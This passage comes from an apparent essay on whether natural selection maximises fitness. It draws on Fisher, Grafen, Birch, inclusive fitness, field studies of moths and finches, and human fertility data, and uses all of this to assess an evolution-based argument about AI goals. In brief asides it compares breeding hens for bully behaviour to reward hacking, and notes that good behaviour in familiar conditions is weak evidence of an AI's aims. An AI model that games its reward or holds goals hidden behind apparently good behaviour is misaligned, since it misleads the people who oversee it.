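| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.36 |
| almost 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.50 |

A tree always has one more offspring than a bush, so trees replace bushes. Average fitness falls from 10 to 3 as the trees spread. Their relative advantage grows, because one extra offspring is a larger proportional gain when every plant has fewer.

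Fisher's theorem still holds in every row. When half the plants are trees, the variance in fitness is 0.25. Dividing this by the average fitness of 6.5 gives 0.0385, which is how much average fitness would rise if trees replaced bushes and the shade stayed the same. But the share of trees also rises by 0.0385, and the added shade reduces each plant's offspring by 8 × 0.0385 = 0.308. Overall, average fitness falls by about 0.27.

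The fall in average fitness can determine whether the population survives. Suppose a drought kills 70% of all seedlings, whatever their parents. Relative fitnesses don't change, so trees spread exactly as before. But a population of bushes would have an average fitness of 3 and grow, while the trees that replace them have an average fitness of 0.9, so their population shrinks.

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether the shade counts as an effect of selection. Birch thinks it does, because selection made trees common. On his view, the quantity in Fisher's theorem, which is never negative, is therefore only part of the effect of selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested calling this quantity the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that this description is empty when selection can't act without changing the environment. The wood is such a case,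 because more trees mean more shade.

Grafen answers that future conditions cannot affect present selection. Which plants leave offspring this year depends on this year's shade, so a measure of this year's selection should not include next year's shade. He also thinks it is a mistake to want a fixed standard of fitness, because a new competitor changes what counts as good design.

Grafen's approach is better for explaining why plants have trunks, but Birch's is better for predicting what will happen to the woodland. Birch's point matters more for the argument from evolution. The claim that evolution has been closing in on one target for millions of years requires a quantity that increases over that time, and a gain that exists only when the environment is held constant does not meet that requirement. In the 2018 paper, Grafen claims only that selection improves fitness, and leaves the question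 of whether it maximises fitness "for future discussion".

### Organisms that seem to choose

Each plant in the wood still seems to maximise its own fitness given the current share of trees, because at every share a plant does better as a tree than as a bush. Gardner uses a similar case, in which selfish individuals outdo their neighbours and leave everyone worse off. He points out that we can predict the direction of change correctly by assuming that individuals look after their own fitness. In his view, population geneticists refuted only the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species.

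Grafen's formal Darwinism project tries to give this idea a mathematical basis. It combines the Price equation with an optimisation problem of the kind used in economics, which consists of a set of options and a quantity to maximise, called the maximand. For an organism, the options are the forms or behaviours open to it, and the maximand is its expected relative fitness.

Grafen connects the two halves with a pair of technical terms. There is "scope for selection" if some heritable quantity would change its average in the next generation, which in practice means that organisms differ in fitness. There is "potential for positive selection" if some available form would spread if it were present. He then proves four links:

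1. If every organism has the best available form, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all organisms fall equally short of the best form, there is potential but no scope. A wood of bushes just before the first trunk would be an example.
3. If organisms differ in fitness, there is scope, and each allele's share changes by its covariance with the maximand.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best available form.

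The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that both alleles in an organism have an equal chance of reaching its offspring, and that all organisms face the same problems. They also assume that an organism's fitness does not depend on how common the different forms are, which strictly speaking rules out plants that shade one another. Andy Gardner and John Welch have proposed avoiding this restriction by treating the rest of the population as part of the environment. A form is then best only relative to a given set of neighbours. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* similarly recommends testing how a rare mutant would do against the established form. A lone bush among trees has 2 offspring and each tree has 3, so the wood of trees is stable, although every plant in it would be better off in a wood of bushes.

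Birch accepts the links but doubts that they show what biologists want them to show. He distinguishes four claims people make when they say selection maximises fitness. Each has counterexamples, and the first two come from the wood.

| Claim | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Populations are stable only where average fitness is highest | A wood of trees is stable at 3, though bushes would average 10 |
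| Selection pushes average fitness up | Trees replace bushes and it falls |
| Populations are stable only where every organism has its best available form | The sickle-cell allele persists in malarial regions |
| Selection pushes populations towards such a point | Three types, each of which beats one rival and loses to the other, replace one another in a cycle |

One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects a person against malaria, while two copies cause severe anaemia. Parents with one copy each can have children with two copies or none, so the population keeps producing people who lack the best combination. The population's genetic makeup is nevertheless stable. There is scope for selection, because people differ in fitness, and potential for selection, because an allele that gave protection without the anaemia would spread.

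The reverse can happen too. Suppose every organism carries one A allele and one B allele and has a fitness of 1, while an organism with two copies of the same allele would have a fitness of 0.5. Every organism already has the best form, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection. After one round of random mating, a quarter of the offspring are AA and a quarter are BB, and average fitness drops to 0.75.

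So Grafen's condition is not the same as stability, and his links don't show where populations come to rest or that they move towards the best form. The third link holds equally well when types replace one another in a cycle, as some toxin-producing bacteria and their rivals do, and when a population steadily improves.

Other arguments can fill part of the gap. Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar. It may stop for a while at a place like the sickle-cell balance, then move on when a mutation removes the genetic obstacle. At its last stop, no individual could do better by changing. But the population gets there only if the right mutations turn up and the environment stays the same for long enough, and no theorem can guarantee these conditions.

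Grafen remains more optimistic. In *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), an overview that Birch quotes, he writes of "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization", barring particular kinds of circumstances. In the abstract, he distinguishes this from what a physicist might mean by maximisation. He denies that a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in only one direction as a system runs, captures the biologist's idea. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later paper in the project, proves a version of Fisher's theorem for more complicated populations but gives no explicit maximisation results.

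Birch seems to have the stronger argument. He agrees that selection has sometimes produced traits close to the best available, but he wants biologists to find out, case by case, which conditions made that possible instead of assuming maximisation everywhere.

### Inclusive fitness as the maximand

If organisms appear to maximise something, the most popular candidate is inclusive fitness. An organism's own number of offspring is a poor candidate because relatives share genes. Suppose an allele makes animals share food with their siblings. Giving food away reduces an animal's number of offspring, but carriers may still have more offspring than other animals because their siblings also carry the allele and feed them. The allele then spreads, even though an animal that wanted as many offspring as possible would accept the food and share none.

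Hamilton's remedy was to credit each animal with its effects on its relatives, as with the foul-tasting caterpillar, and to subtract their effects on it. If helping costs the helper *c* offspring and gives a relative *b* more, an allele for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is their relatedness. Subtracting the help received prevents the same offspring from being counted twice, once for the helper and once for the animal it helped. It also leaves a quantity that depends on what the animal itself does, which is why Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, prefer Hamilton's measure to methods that count the offspring an animal has with its relatives' help. Those methods predict allele shares correctly in more situations, but an animal can't adjust its relatives' genes and so can't look designed to adjust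 them.

Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, work through a model in which young animals either stay in the group where they were born or leave for another. All groups are equally good, and a fraction *μ* of those who leave die on the way, so leaving looks pointless. But an animal that leaves makes room for its relatives. If *z* is the share that leave, the inclusive-fitness effect of a slightly greater tendency to leave is proportional to

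−*μ* + *r*(1 − *z*)/(1 − *μz*)

Setting this to zero gives *z* = (*r* − *μ*)/(*r* − *μ*²). If 20% of leavers die and relatedness within the group is one half, about 65% should leave, which a field biologist could test. Average fitness is 1 whatever the animals do, because the number of places never changes. Selection can therefore shape behaviour in detail without raising average fitness.

Wild and West's model assumes that selection is weak, meaning that the animals differ only slightly in their tendency to leave. Simple models also assume that effects add together. If two hunters together catch more than twice what either catches alone, it is unclear how much of the extra meat to credit to each, which makes inclusive fitness hard to define. Critics such as Martin Nowak and Benjamin Allen have long raised this objection. Levin and Grafen accept the technical point but defend inclusive fitness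 as an approximation that field biologists could hardly do without.

Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions object on different grounds. They imagine a species that breeds in pairs, where one partner has two offspring but only with the other's help. If inclusive fitness excludes everything that depends on a partner, the breeder's is zero and the helper's is 2*r*, so every animal should prefer to be the helper. They propose "folk inclusive fitness", which includes the effects of help received. Wild and West agree that the conclusion is wrong but blame a misreading of Hamilton. They would remove only the effects of partners differing from the population average, so normal help would still count. This is a good reply, but it makes what an organism appears to maximise depend on what the rest of the population normally does.

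In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch says that a biologist can assume that animals maximise inclusive fitness, because the assumption leads to good research, without believing that they generally come close to doing so. Birch is sceptical of that belief. The record of successful predictions supports the approach, but it is partly a result of biologists' habit of revising a model when its prediction fails.

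### Which unit, and how to count

Even where selection maximises something, that quantity depends on whose copies one counts. An ordinary allele reaches half of its carrier's offspring. Suppose another allele reaches 90% of them but lowers the number of offspring by 20%. For every offspring that a normal animal would have, this allele makes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 copies, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary allele in a normal animal. While it is rare, it becomes 44% more common each generation, even though every animal that carries it has fewer offspring.

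Unlinked genes in the same animal also make fewer copies, 0.4 instead of 0.5, so selection favours any of them that suppresses the cheat. Levin and Grafen borrow the phrase "parliament of the genes" for this, and argue that the majority usually wins, which is why an animal's parts work together well enough for biologists to treat it as having one interest. If so, the individual organism is usually a good unit because cheats are usually suppressed, whereas Grafen's proofs assume from the start that inheritance is fair.

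The answer is different for larger units. A wood as a whole would do best with bushes, but selection produces trees. Success can also mean the number of individuals alive, by which ocean bacteria far outdo every animal, or total weight, by which plants lead. Neither measures fitness in the biologists' sense, and whether humans count as an evolutionary success depends heavily on which measure a person has in mind.

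An online post, *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, asks why biologists compare an allele with its rivals in the same species instead of counting all its descendants. One commenter replies that the original derivations do use absolute numbers, and that relative fitness is only a convenient way to rewrite them when population size is constant. When population size changes, biologists need the absolute numbers as well. The commenter is right about the mathematics and right that biologists have worked on this. But the post raises a fair objection to the unqualified claim that evolution optimises "for fitness", because an allele can increase its share every generation until the population dies out, as the allele for trunks does in the drought-stricken wood.

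Fisher also gave each age a weight, called its reproductive value, because a newborn and an adult in its prime do not contribute equally to future generations. Grafen thinks the theorem's real achievement is less the proof that some quantity improves than the definition of fitness that makes this true for animals of different ages with complicated genetics. This is a strong defence of Fisher, and it also suggests that biologists constructed the quantity to fit selection, as one would expect them to do to arrive at a good measure.

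### What "as if" implies about minds

A biologist can predict a good deal about trees by asking what a plant would do if it wanted light and had to use energy to grow a trunk, even though trees don't want anything. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* takes from J. S. Kennedy a distinction between genuine anthropomorphism, which ascribes human feelings to things that are not human, and mock anthropomorphism, which only borrows the language. It also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The paper recommends doing this even for single genes. Since the method works for genes, which don't want anything either, its success with an animal can't show that the animal has the goal used to predict its behaviour.

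Saying that organisms behave "as if maximising" their inclusive fitness therefore implies only that they will tend to do what serves it in the conditions that shaped them, provided that selection had enough time and suitable mutations to work with. They need not have any idea of fitness, and their behaviour may stop serving it when conditions change.

In this weak sense, the first step of the argument from evolution is acceptable as an approximation, and it helps the argument. If an animal can look like a fitness maximiser in familiar surroundings without having that aim, then good behaviour in familiar surroundings is poor evidence of an aim. Yudkowsky and Soares say something close to this about AI. The weak sense does not support the further idea that evolution tried and failed to give humans the goal of spreading their genes, because "as if" models do not require anyone to have that goal.

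Squirrels might bury nuts because they are planning for winter, or because they have an urge to in autumn. To find out, a biologist would have to change the conditions, perhaps by feeding some squirrels all year round and seeing whether they still bury nuts once they have learned that food never runs out. Calculating inclusive fitness can't settle the question, because squirrels that plan and squirrels that follow an urge have the same fitness if they bury nuts in the same way and use the same energy.

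## How selection is measured in laboratory and wild populations

Biologists who study wild animals mark and measure them, then record which ones survive and how many young they raise. There is no breeder to tell them which traits were selected, so they use these records to work out how much selection there was and, with much more difficulty, which traits it favoured.

### The opportunity for selection

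Crow (1958), in *Some Possibilities for Measuring Selection Intensities in Man*, suggested a measure that needs no information about traits at all. It is the variance in the number of offspring divided by the square of the average number,

*I* = *V*/*w̄*²

which is the same as the variance of relative fitness. Crow called it the index of total selection, and biologists now usually call it the opportunity for selection. If offspring inherited their parents' fitness exactly, average fitness would rise by the fraction *I* in one generation. Real inheritance is less exact, so *I* is an upper limit. It also limits how far selection can shift a trait. Within one generation, selection can move a trait's average by at most √*I* standard deviations, where a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an individual from the average.

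If animals differ only in whether they survive, *I* is the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors. The breeder rejected 20 moths and kept 80, so *I* was 0.25, and no trait's average could have moved by more than half a standard deviation. But *I* would also have been 0.25 if the breeder had chosen the 80 moths by lot, without selecting for anything. Even in the original population, the colour gene accounts for only 0.03 ÷ 0.80² = 0.047 of the 0.25. The rest comes from whatever allowed some moths to breed while others with the same genotype did not.

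Crow applied the index to American women. Those in their late forties in 1910 had borne 3.9 children on average, and those of the same age in 1950 had borne 2.3. With rough allowances for early death (50% for the older group and 30% for the younger), *I* fell from 2.57 to 2.06. The fall was due to lower mortality, since the part due to differences in fertility rose from 0.78 to 1.14. Crow warned that much of this variation is not genetic. In *Is selection ready when opportunity knocks?*, Ferguson and Fairbairn (2001) compared *I* with measured selection on body size in a waterstrider, an insect that walks on ponds. They add that selection needs variation in fitness, but such variation can exist without selection.

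### The slope of fitness on a trait

To find out what selection favoured, a biologist has to name a trait. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, introduced the method that field biologists have relied on ever since. They measure the trait in every animal, divide each animal's survival or number of offspring by the population average, and plot this relative fitness against the trait. The slope of the best-fitting line, or selection gradient, is the strength of selection on that trait. For a single trait,

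*β* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/Var(*z*)

where *w* is relative fitness and *z* is the trait. The covariance is the same one as in the Price equation. For the breeder's moths, with *z* as the number of light alleles, the slope is 0.3125, which is also the selection coefficient calculated earlier.

Biologists usually measure traits in standard deviations so that they can compare beaks with wings. Lande and Arnold tried the method on sparrows and bugs caught in storms and found slopes as steep as 0.74, when many biologists thought selection was too weak to measure in the field. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) reviews later work. A survey of thousands of estimates found an average slope of 0.16, ignoring direction, which means that an animal one standard deviation from the average has fitness about 16% above or below average. Small samples exaggerate slopes, and a later analysis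 suggested that the true average could be as low as 0.05.

The method is most useful when traits go together. Suppose pale moths tend to have long antennae, with a correlation of 0.8, and the survivors of some hazard are on average 0.30 standard deviations paler than before and have antennae 0.24 standard deviations longer. Taken alone, each trait looks favoured. With both traits in the regression, the slopes are

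paleness: (0.30 − 0.8 × 0.24) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = 0.30

antennae: (0.24 − 0.8 × 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = 0

so the antennae were only along for the ride. Price, Grant and Gibbs (1984), in *Recurrent patterns of natural selection in a population of Darwin's finches*, found a real case that surprised them. (This is a different Price from the one with the equation.) During three periods of high mortality, selection directly favoured deeper beaks but narrower ones, although large beaks tend to be both deep and wide.

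If the correlation were 1, the formula would divide by zero, so no regression can separate two alleles that always occur together. Unmeasured traits are a worse problem. A biologist who recorded only antennae would get a slope of 0.24 and might conclude that the moths need long antennae. Differences in health are a common source of this error, because good health can produce both a showy trait and many offspring. Experiments help to rule out such errors. When Malte Andersson cut and glued the tails of male widowbirds in Africa, the males with lengthened tails attracted more mates, so the tail itself mattered.

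A flat regression line doesn't show that a trait is unimportant either. Crow cites Haldane's example of birth weight, in which 98.3% of babies of the best weight survived, compared with 95.9% of all babies. Very light and very heavy babies were both at greater risk, so a straight line fitted to survival against weight might be nearly flat. Lande and Arnold add squared terms to the regression to detect cases like this, where fitness peaks at intermediate values. Grafen objected in 1988 that their method detects selection in progress, whereas most biologists want to know what a trait is for. He recommended altering the trait to find out. Svensson answers that a trait held at its best value is also under selection in progress. Both are right, and the widowbird experiment is the kind of evidence Grafen wanted.

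### Peppered moths

Haldane estimated that dark peppered moths had an advantage of about 0.33 per generation while they were spreading through sooty Britain. Soot declined after the Clean Air Act of 1956 and later laws, and dark moths have declined since about 1970. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug*, which collects these figures for comparison with another insect, gives estimates of selection against dark moths at 26 British sites, ranging from 0.018 to 0.208 with an average of 0.113.

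Biologists calculated these numbers from changes in how common the dark moths were, so the numbers can't show that birds were responsible. Early experiments pointed to birds, but critics complained that the experimenters had pinned dead moths to tree trunks or released live ones at unnaturally high densities. Michael Majerus therefore spent six years on a much larger experiment in a garden near Cambridge. He died before publishing it, and Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed the results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*.

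Each night Majerus put one moth into each of 12 netting sleeves around randomly chosen branches. He removed the sleeves before dawn, noted where each moth had settled, and counted a moth as eaten if it was missing four hours after sunrise. Through binoculars he saw birds take about a quarter of the missing moths. Of 4,522 pale moths, 21% disappeared, compared with 29% of 342 dark ones. After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimate that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was 9% lower than a pale moth's, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 16%. Dark moths fell from 12% of the local population in 2001 to 1% in 2007, which implies a fitness disadvantage of 10% to 20% per generation. The daily difference in survival compounds to about 17% over two days, which is within that range.

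Majerus also found that 35% of the 135 wild moths he saw resting in trees were on trunks, so trunks are not an abnormal resting place, as critics had suggested they were. He tested bats too, which some had proposed as the real cause, and they showed no significant preference for either colour. *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* reports a later field test in which wild birds were much less likely to find pale replica moths on lichen-covered bark.

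This is about as good as field evidence gets for a selected trait and the cause of its advantage. But Majerus's experiment covers only the decline, and the case for the earlier rise depends on historical records and the older experiments.

### Finches on Daphne Major

Peter and Rosemary Grant have studied the finches of Daphne Major, a Galápagos island with an area of a third of a square kilometre, since 1973. The medium ground finch prefers small seeds. In dry years these run out, and the finches turn to the large, woody fruits of a plant called *Tribulus*, which only birds with big beaks can open. *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2006) compares two droughts in which almost the same amount of rain fell.

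| | 1977 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 24 mm | 25 mm |
| Large ground finches on the island | 2 to 14 visitors | about 150 residents |
| Medium ground finches in the sample | 219 | 71 |
| Share that survived | 44% | 41% |
| Opportunity for selection from deaths | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| Selection on beak size, males | +0.80 | −1.02 |
| Selection on beak size, females | +0.74 | −0.92 |

The last two rows are selection differentials, which measure how far selection shifted the average, in standard deviations. Selection favoured big beaks in 1977 but switched to small ones in 2004 because a competitor, the large ground finch, had settled on the island in late 1982. Each large ground finch eats enough *Tribulus* in a day to feed two medium ground finches, and by 2004 the two species had nearly exhausted the supply. The Grants watched at least 90 birds search for *Tribulus*, and none got seeds from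 more than two pieces of fruit in the time that birds in the 1970s had needed to get seeds from 9 to 22. All 68 dead finches they examined had empty stomachs.

The next generation had beaks 0.70 standard deviations smaller, the largest evolutionary change in 33 years of study. The breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*, predicts such a response *R* by multiplying the selection differential *S* by the trait's heritability *h*², the share of its variation that comes from additive genetic differences. Here it predicted a decrease of 0.66 to 1.00 standard deviations. The Grants could therefore predict the next generation's beaks well once they had measured selection on its parents, but they could not have predicted in 1977 which beaks would do best in the next severe drought.

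They had no second island without large ground finches for comparison, and they acknowledge that proving competition's role definitively would require replicated experiments. But the reversal itself is hard to dismiss as chance because it was large in both sexes.

Gibbs and Grant (1987) reported in *Ecological Consequences of an Exceptionally Strong El Nino Event on Darwin's Finches* that the rains of 1982 and 1983 increased small seeds from 20% to over 80% of the seed supply by weight. Finches with small beaks then did better for a while. Grant and Grant, in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, found that between 1972 and 2001 selection on the medium ground finch went in each direction equally often. Its average beak size was almost the same in 2001 as in 1973, so measurements from only those two years would have missed the changes in beak size in between, though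 they would have shown smaller bodies and more pointed beaks. In the cactus finch on the same island, selection repeatedly favoured larger bodies and never favoured smaller beaks. Svensson warns that some of the fluctuation reported in studies of this kind is sampling error, which is a fair worry about the many small changes but less so about the two droughts.

The Lande–Arnold method cannot test the claim that selection favoured fitness itself in both droughts and that beak size was only the means. If relative fitness replaces the trait, the slope is Cov(*w*, *w*)/Var(*w*), which is always exactly 1. The covariance is the opportunity for selection, which is positive whenever some animals do better than others, even by chance. The claim would therefore fit any data. The Grants' slope for beak size could have been flat, so finding steep slopes in opposite directions was informative. Their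 data neither show nor rule out that evolution had a single target throughout.

### Bacteria that beat each other in turn

*Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors* (Kerr, Riley and colleagues, 2002) describes a population in which selection leads back to where it started. The population consists of three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produces a toxin that kills the second, sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the third, resistant strain, because the altered surface proteins that keep the toxin out of resistant cells also take in food less well. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin-producing strain, which grows more slowly because it carries the toxin genes.

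The three strains cannot be given fixed scores such that the higher score always wins. The toxin-producer would have to score higher than the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain higher than the resistant strain, and the resistant strain higher than the toxin-producer, which is impossible for any three numbers. On a small patch of a dish, toxin-producers can replace sensitive cells, resistant cells can replace the toxin-producers, and sensitive cells can replace the resistant cells. Any quantity that depends only on which bacteria occupy the patch then returns to its original value, so selection cannot have increased it at every step.

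Whether all three strains survive depends on how far the bacteria spread. When they interacted only with near neighbours, all three survived, each displacing another across the dish. *The diversity game* (Toma, 2002) reports that when Kerr and colleagues let them mix over larger distances, diversity quickly disappeared and the resistant strain took over. This makes sense, because once the toxin has killed all the sensitive cells, nothing is left that can outgrow the resistant ones. In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) modelled individuals that move around. In their model, a little movement lets all three types persist, but too much leaves only one, as mixing did in the experiment.

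The same three strains, with the same genes, can replace one another in turn indefinitely, or one can displace the other two. The experiment shows that selection doesn't always move a population towards an endpoint, but it doesn't measure how often wild populations behave this way. In the well-mixed case, an observer who arrived late would see steady progress towards resistance.

### Hens in shared cages

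Farmers do have a goal when they breed animals. A farmer who wants more eggs might breed from the hens that lay the most, but in a shared cage a hen can lay more than her neighbours by pecking them and taking their food.

In an invented example, four hens share a cage, and a peaceful hen lays 5 eggs a week. A bully lays one more but reduces each cagemate's laying by one egg. In any mixed cage, each bully lays two more eggs than each peaceful hen, so a farmer who picks the best layers picks bullies. Yet a cage of four peaceful hens produces 20 eggs a week, while a cage of four bullies produces 12. By trying to get more eggs, the farmer has selected for aggression, a failure that resembles what AI developers call reward hacking. A farmer who compared whole cages would choose the peaceful hens.

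Starting in 1982, Muir tried the second approach with White Leghorns (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) explain that the breeders judged families on survival as well as egg production. Yearly mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth.

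Muir compared the group-selected hens with an unselected flock kept one hen to a cage, although people often retell the experiment as a contest with individually selected hens that began killing each other. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that selecting groups works, but only indirect evidence of what goes wrong when selecting individuals. The indirect evidence is still quite good, because such a large drop in deaths suggests that the original flock had inherited differences in how hens treated their cagemates, or in how well they coped with being pecked. A farmer who looked only at each hen's own eggs would have ignored how she treated her cagemates, and might have made that treatment worse.

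### When measures of fitness disagree

All these estimates depend on what the biologist decides to count. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* compares two common choices, the expected number of offspring in a lifetime, *W*, and the rate at which a type's numbers grow per unit of time, *r*, also called the Malthusian parameter. If individuals give birth at a rate *b* and die at a rate *d*, they live for 1/*d* on average, so *W* = *b*/*d* and *r* = *b* − *d*. The first row below is the paper's example, and the other two extend it.

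| Type | Births per year | Deaths per year | *W* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Fast | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Short-lived | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The slow and fast types have the same number of offspring per lifetime, so a biologist who measured *W* would report no selection between them. But the fast type goes through more generations in the same time, so if the two start out equally common, it makes up 73% of the population after ten years. This shift could happen after a storm has killed most of a population and left it plenty of room to grow. In a crowded population, where births only balance deaths, *W* is 1 and *r* is 0 for both types, so the two measures agree.

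The two measures disagree in the opposite way for the slow and short-lived types. These grow at the same rate, so selection measured by *r* is zero, although the slow type leaves more offspring per lifetime. The difference matters most for a new mutant. In this simple model, a line with a single founder eventually dies out with probability *d*/*b*, which is 50% for the slow type and 67% for the short-lived one. The growth rate predicts how common a type will be by a certain date, while the number of lifetime offspring helps predict whether a new type will become established.

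This is an argument from a model, but the Grants' finches offer a similar case from the field. Beak size had a large effect on which birds survived the droughts of 1977 and 2004. Yet in earlier analyses cited in the 30-year study, differences in body and beak had little influence on how many offspring a bird produced over its lifetime that survived to breed. The two findings are compatible, since a drought lasts a year or two and a beak that helps in one year can be a handicap in another. But the evidence for selection on beaks is strong when fitness means survival through a drought and weak when it means offspring over a lifetime, so anyone who says that selection was raising the finches' fitness has to specify which they mean.

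## What human reproduction shows

The second step of the argument from evolution is that human beings do not pursue genetic fitness. Assessing this claim requires evidence of both what people want and how many descendants they have. Someone might leave few descendants despite trying hard to leave many, and a medieval peasant might leave dozens without ever thinking about it. Unlike other animals, people can say whether they want descendants, and parish registers and census offices have recorded how many they went on to have. All of this evidence is observational, since researchers do not assign family sizes at random.

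### Carrying out adaptations

In the late 1980s the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that organisms carry out adaptations, and that people should not be described as if they calculated their fitness. The anthropologist Donald Symons held a similar view. An adaptation is a specific mechanism, such as a taste for sugar, that spread because it tended to increase reproduction in the environment where it evolved. It responds to a cue, in this case sweetness, and keeps responding when the cue no longer leads to offspring. On this view, the brain of a person who enjoys diet cola is working normally.

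Calculating fitness directly would have been hard. A decision's effect on how many great-grandchildren a person has appears only after decades, too late to learn from, and nobody had the concept of a gene until about 150 years ago. One commenter on Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that a mutation that made people care directly about their fitness would have spread quickly if it had ever appeared. But such a mutation could only have worked in minds that already understood the concept of fitness.

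Behavioural ecologists test people much as they test birds, by comparing their subjects' behaviour with the behaviour that would leave the most descendants. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* describes a common assumption in the field that people in industrial societies probably don't maximise fitness, because they have few children and many have none. This assumption may partly explain why researchers have paid more attention to small-scale societies.

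Both approaches can be right about the same person, because we learn no more about a person's motives when they pass the behavioural ecologists' test than we would about a squirrel's. We can learn more when a person fails the test, if they knew of an easy way to leave more descendants and weren't interested.

### Whether small families leave more descendants

A small family does not necessarily mean low fitness, because parents have limited food, time and money, and a child who gets too little may die or never find a partner. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, treat the number of children as the parents' income divided by what they invest in each child.

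| Children | Units for each | Harsh conditions: chance that a child grows up and breeds | Expected breeding children | Safe conditions: chance | Expected breeding children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 0.95 | 2.9 |

In harsh conditions, a couple would have the most grandchildren with four children. Once nearly every child survives, six would be best, and the extra investment each child gets in a smaller family produces no additional grandchildren.

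Kaplan and colleagues think something like this has happened. Among foragers, wealth was mostly food. Breastfeeding and the mother's nutrition affected how soon she could conceive again, so a good food supply led to more children. The body has no similar response to money or land. People also still have an evolved readiness to invest in skills when skills are rewarded, and schooling pays very well in a modern economy. Parents therefore spend longer on their own education, start families later, and spend more on each child. Kaplan and colleagues cite their earlier study of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, as evidence that this behaviour doesn't maximise fitness.

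Other researchers have suggested that having fewer children eventually leads to more descendants, because rich descendants will have more children. A commenter quoted in *I disagree humans don't optimize IGF* (inclusive genetic fitness) argues informally that children from bad homes seem less likely to have children themselves, so raising children well can lead to more descendants in the long run. Testing this requires records covering several generations, which Sweden has.

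Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala's university hospital between 1915 and 1929, along with all their registered descendants up to 2009. They estimated how many more children each living descendant would have and multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, and so on). The total estimates how many more times living descendants will pass on the original person's genes.

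Growing up in a small family improved people's education and income. People from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than people from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to enter university and earned more, and some of the advantage reached their grandchildren. But beyond the first generation, a small family did not improve survival, chances of marriage or number of children. The people in the study had 1.7 children on average, and those who had more left more descendants. This relationship was linear even for the largest families. Number of children alone accounted for 71% of the variation in estimated long-term fitness.

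The Albuquerque study had already found that smaller families help children's education or income without raising their fertility. But it covered only men, and Goodman and colleagues describe its sampling as opportunistic. Their own study is much better evidence, though it comes from one region of a country with an unusually generous welfare state. It also can't show what would have happened if a particular couple with two children had had five, since couples who have five may be healthier or keener on family life. Still, for two to be the best number, each further child would have to reduce the family's other descendants by about as many as it added, and the data show no sign of that.

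People in the study from low-status homes also had their first child earlier, at 25.8 on average, compared with 27.2 for those from high-status homes. Starting earlier is an advantage in a growing population but a disadvantage in a shrinking one. At 1.7 children per couple, each generation is 0.85 times the size of the last, so a line with five generations in a century shrinks to 44% of its original size, while a line with four shrinks to 52%.

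The shortfall is not confined to rich countries. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* (Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson, 2012) compared family sizes in sub-Saharan Africa with the family size that would leave the most surviving children. Even in the country with the highest mortality, where almost one child in four dies before the age of five, women had far fewer children than the estimated optimum. The one reported exception is the Dogon of Mali, for whom each additional child raises the odds of a child's death by 26%. The benefit of having more children can also differ within a country. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) found that among landless women in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, the gain in fitness from bearing more children shrank as families grew, but that this did not happen among landowning women.

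The African result seems to conflict with the view that people followed fitness closely until modern technology arrived. Perhaps they never did, or perhaps the estimated optimum is too high because it accounts for child deaths but not for other harms, such as damage to the mother's health. Lawson and colleagues add that their data come from women's recollections, and that today's patterns of mortality may differ from ancestral ones.

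Birth rates have fallen a long way since the Uppsala cohort's children were born. *A lot of people want kids*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that births per woman fell in every region between 1950 and 2023. In the most industrialised regions, they went from roughly three or four to two or fewer, which is below the 2.1 or so a population needs to replace itself. Birth rates understate how much people want children because, as Kaplan and colleagues point out, many people who delay for a career or the right partner end up with fewer than they had hoped for. A couple who wanted three children and had one have fewer than they wanted, as well as fewer than selection would favour.

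### Sotala's case for continuity

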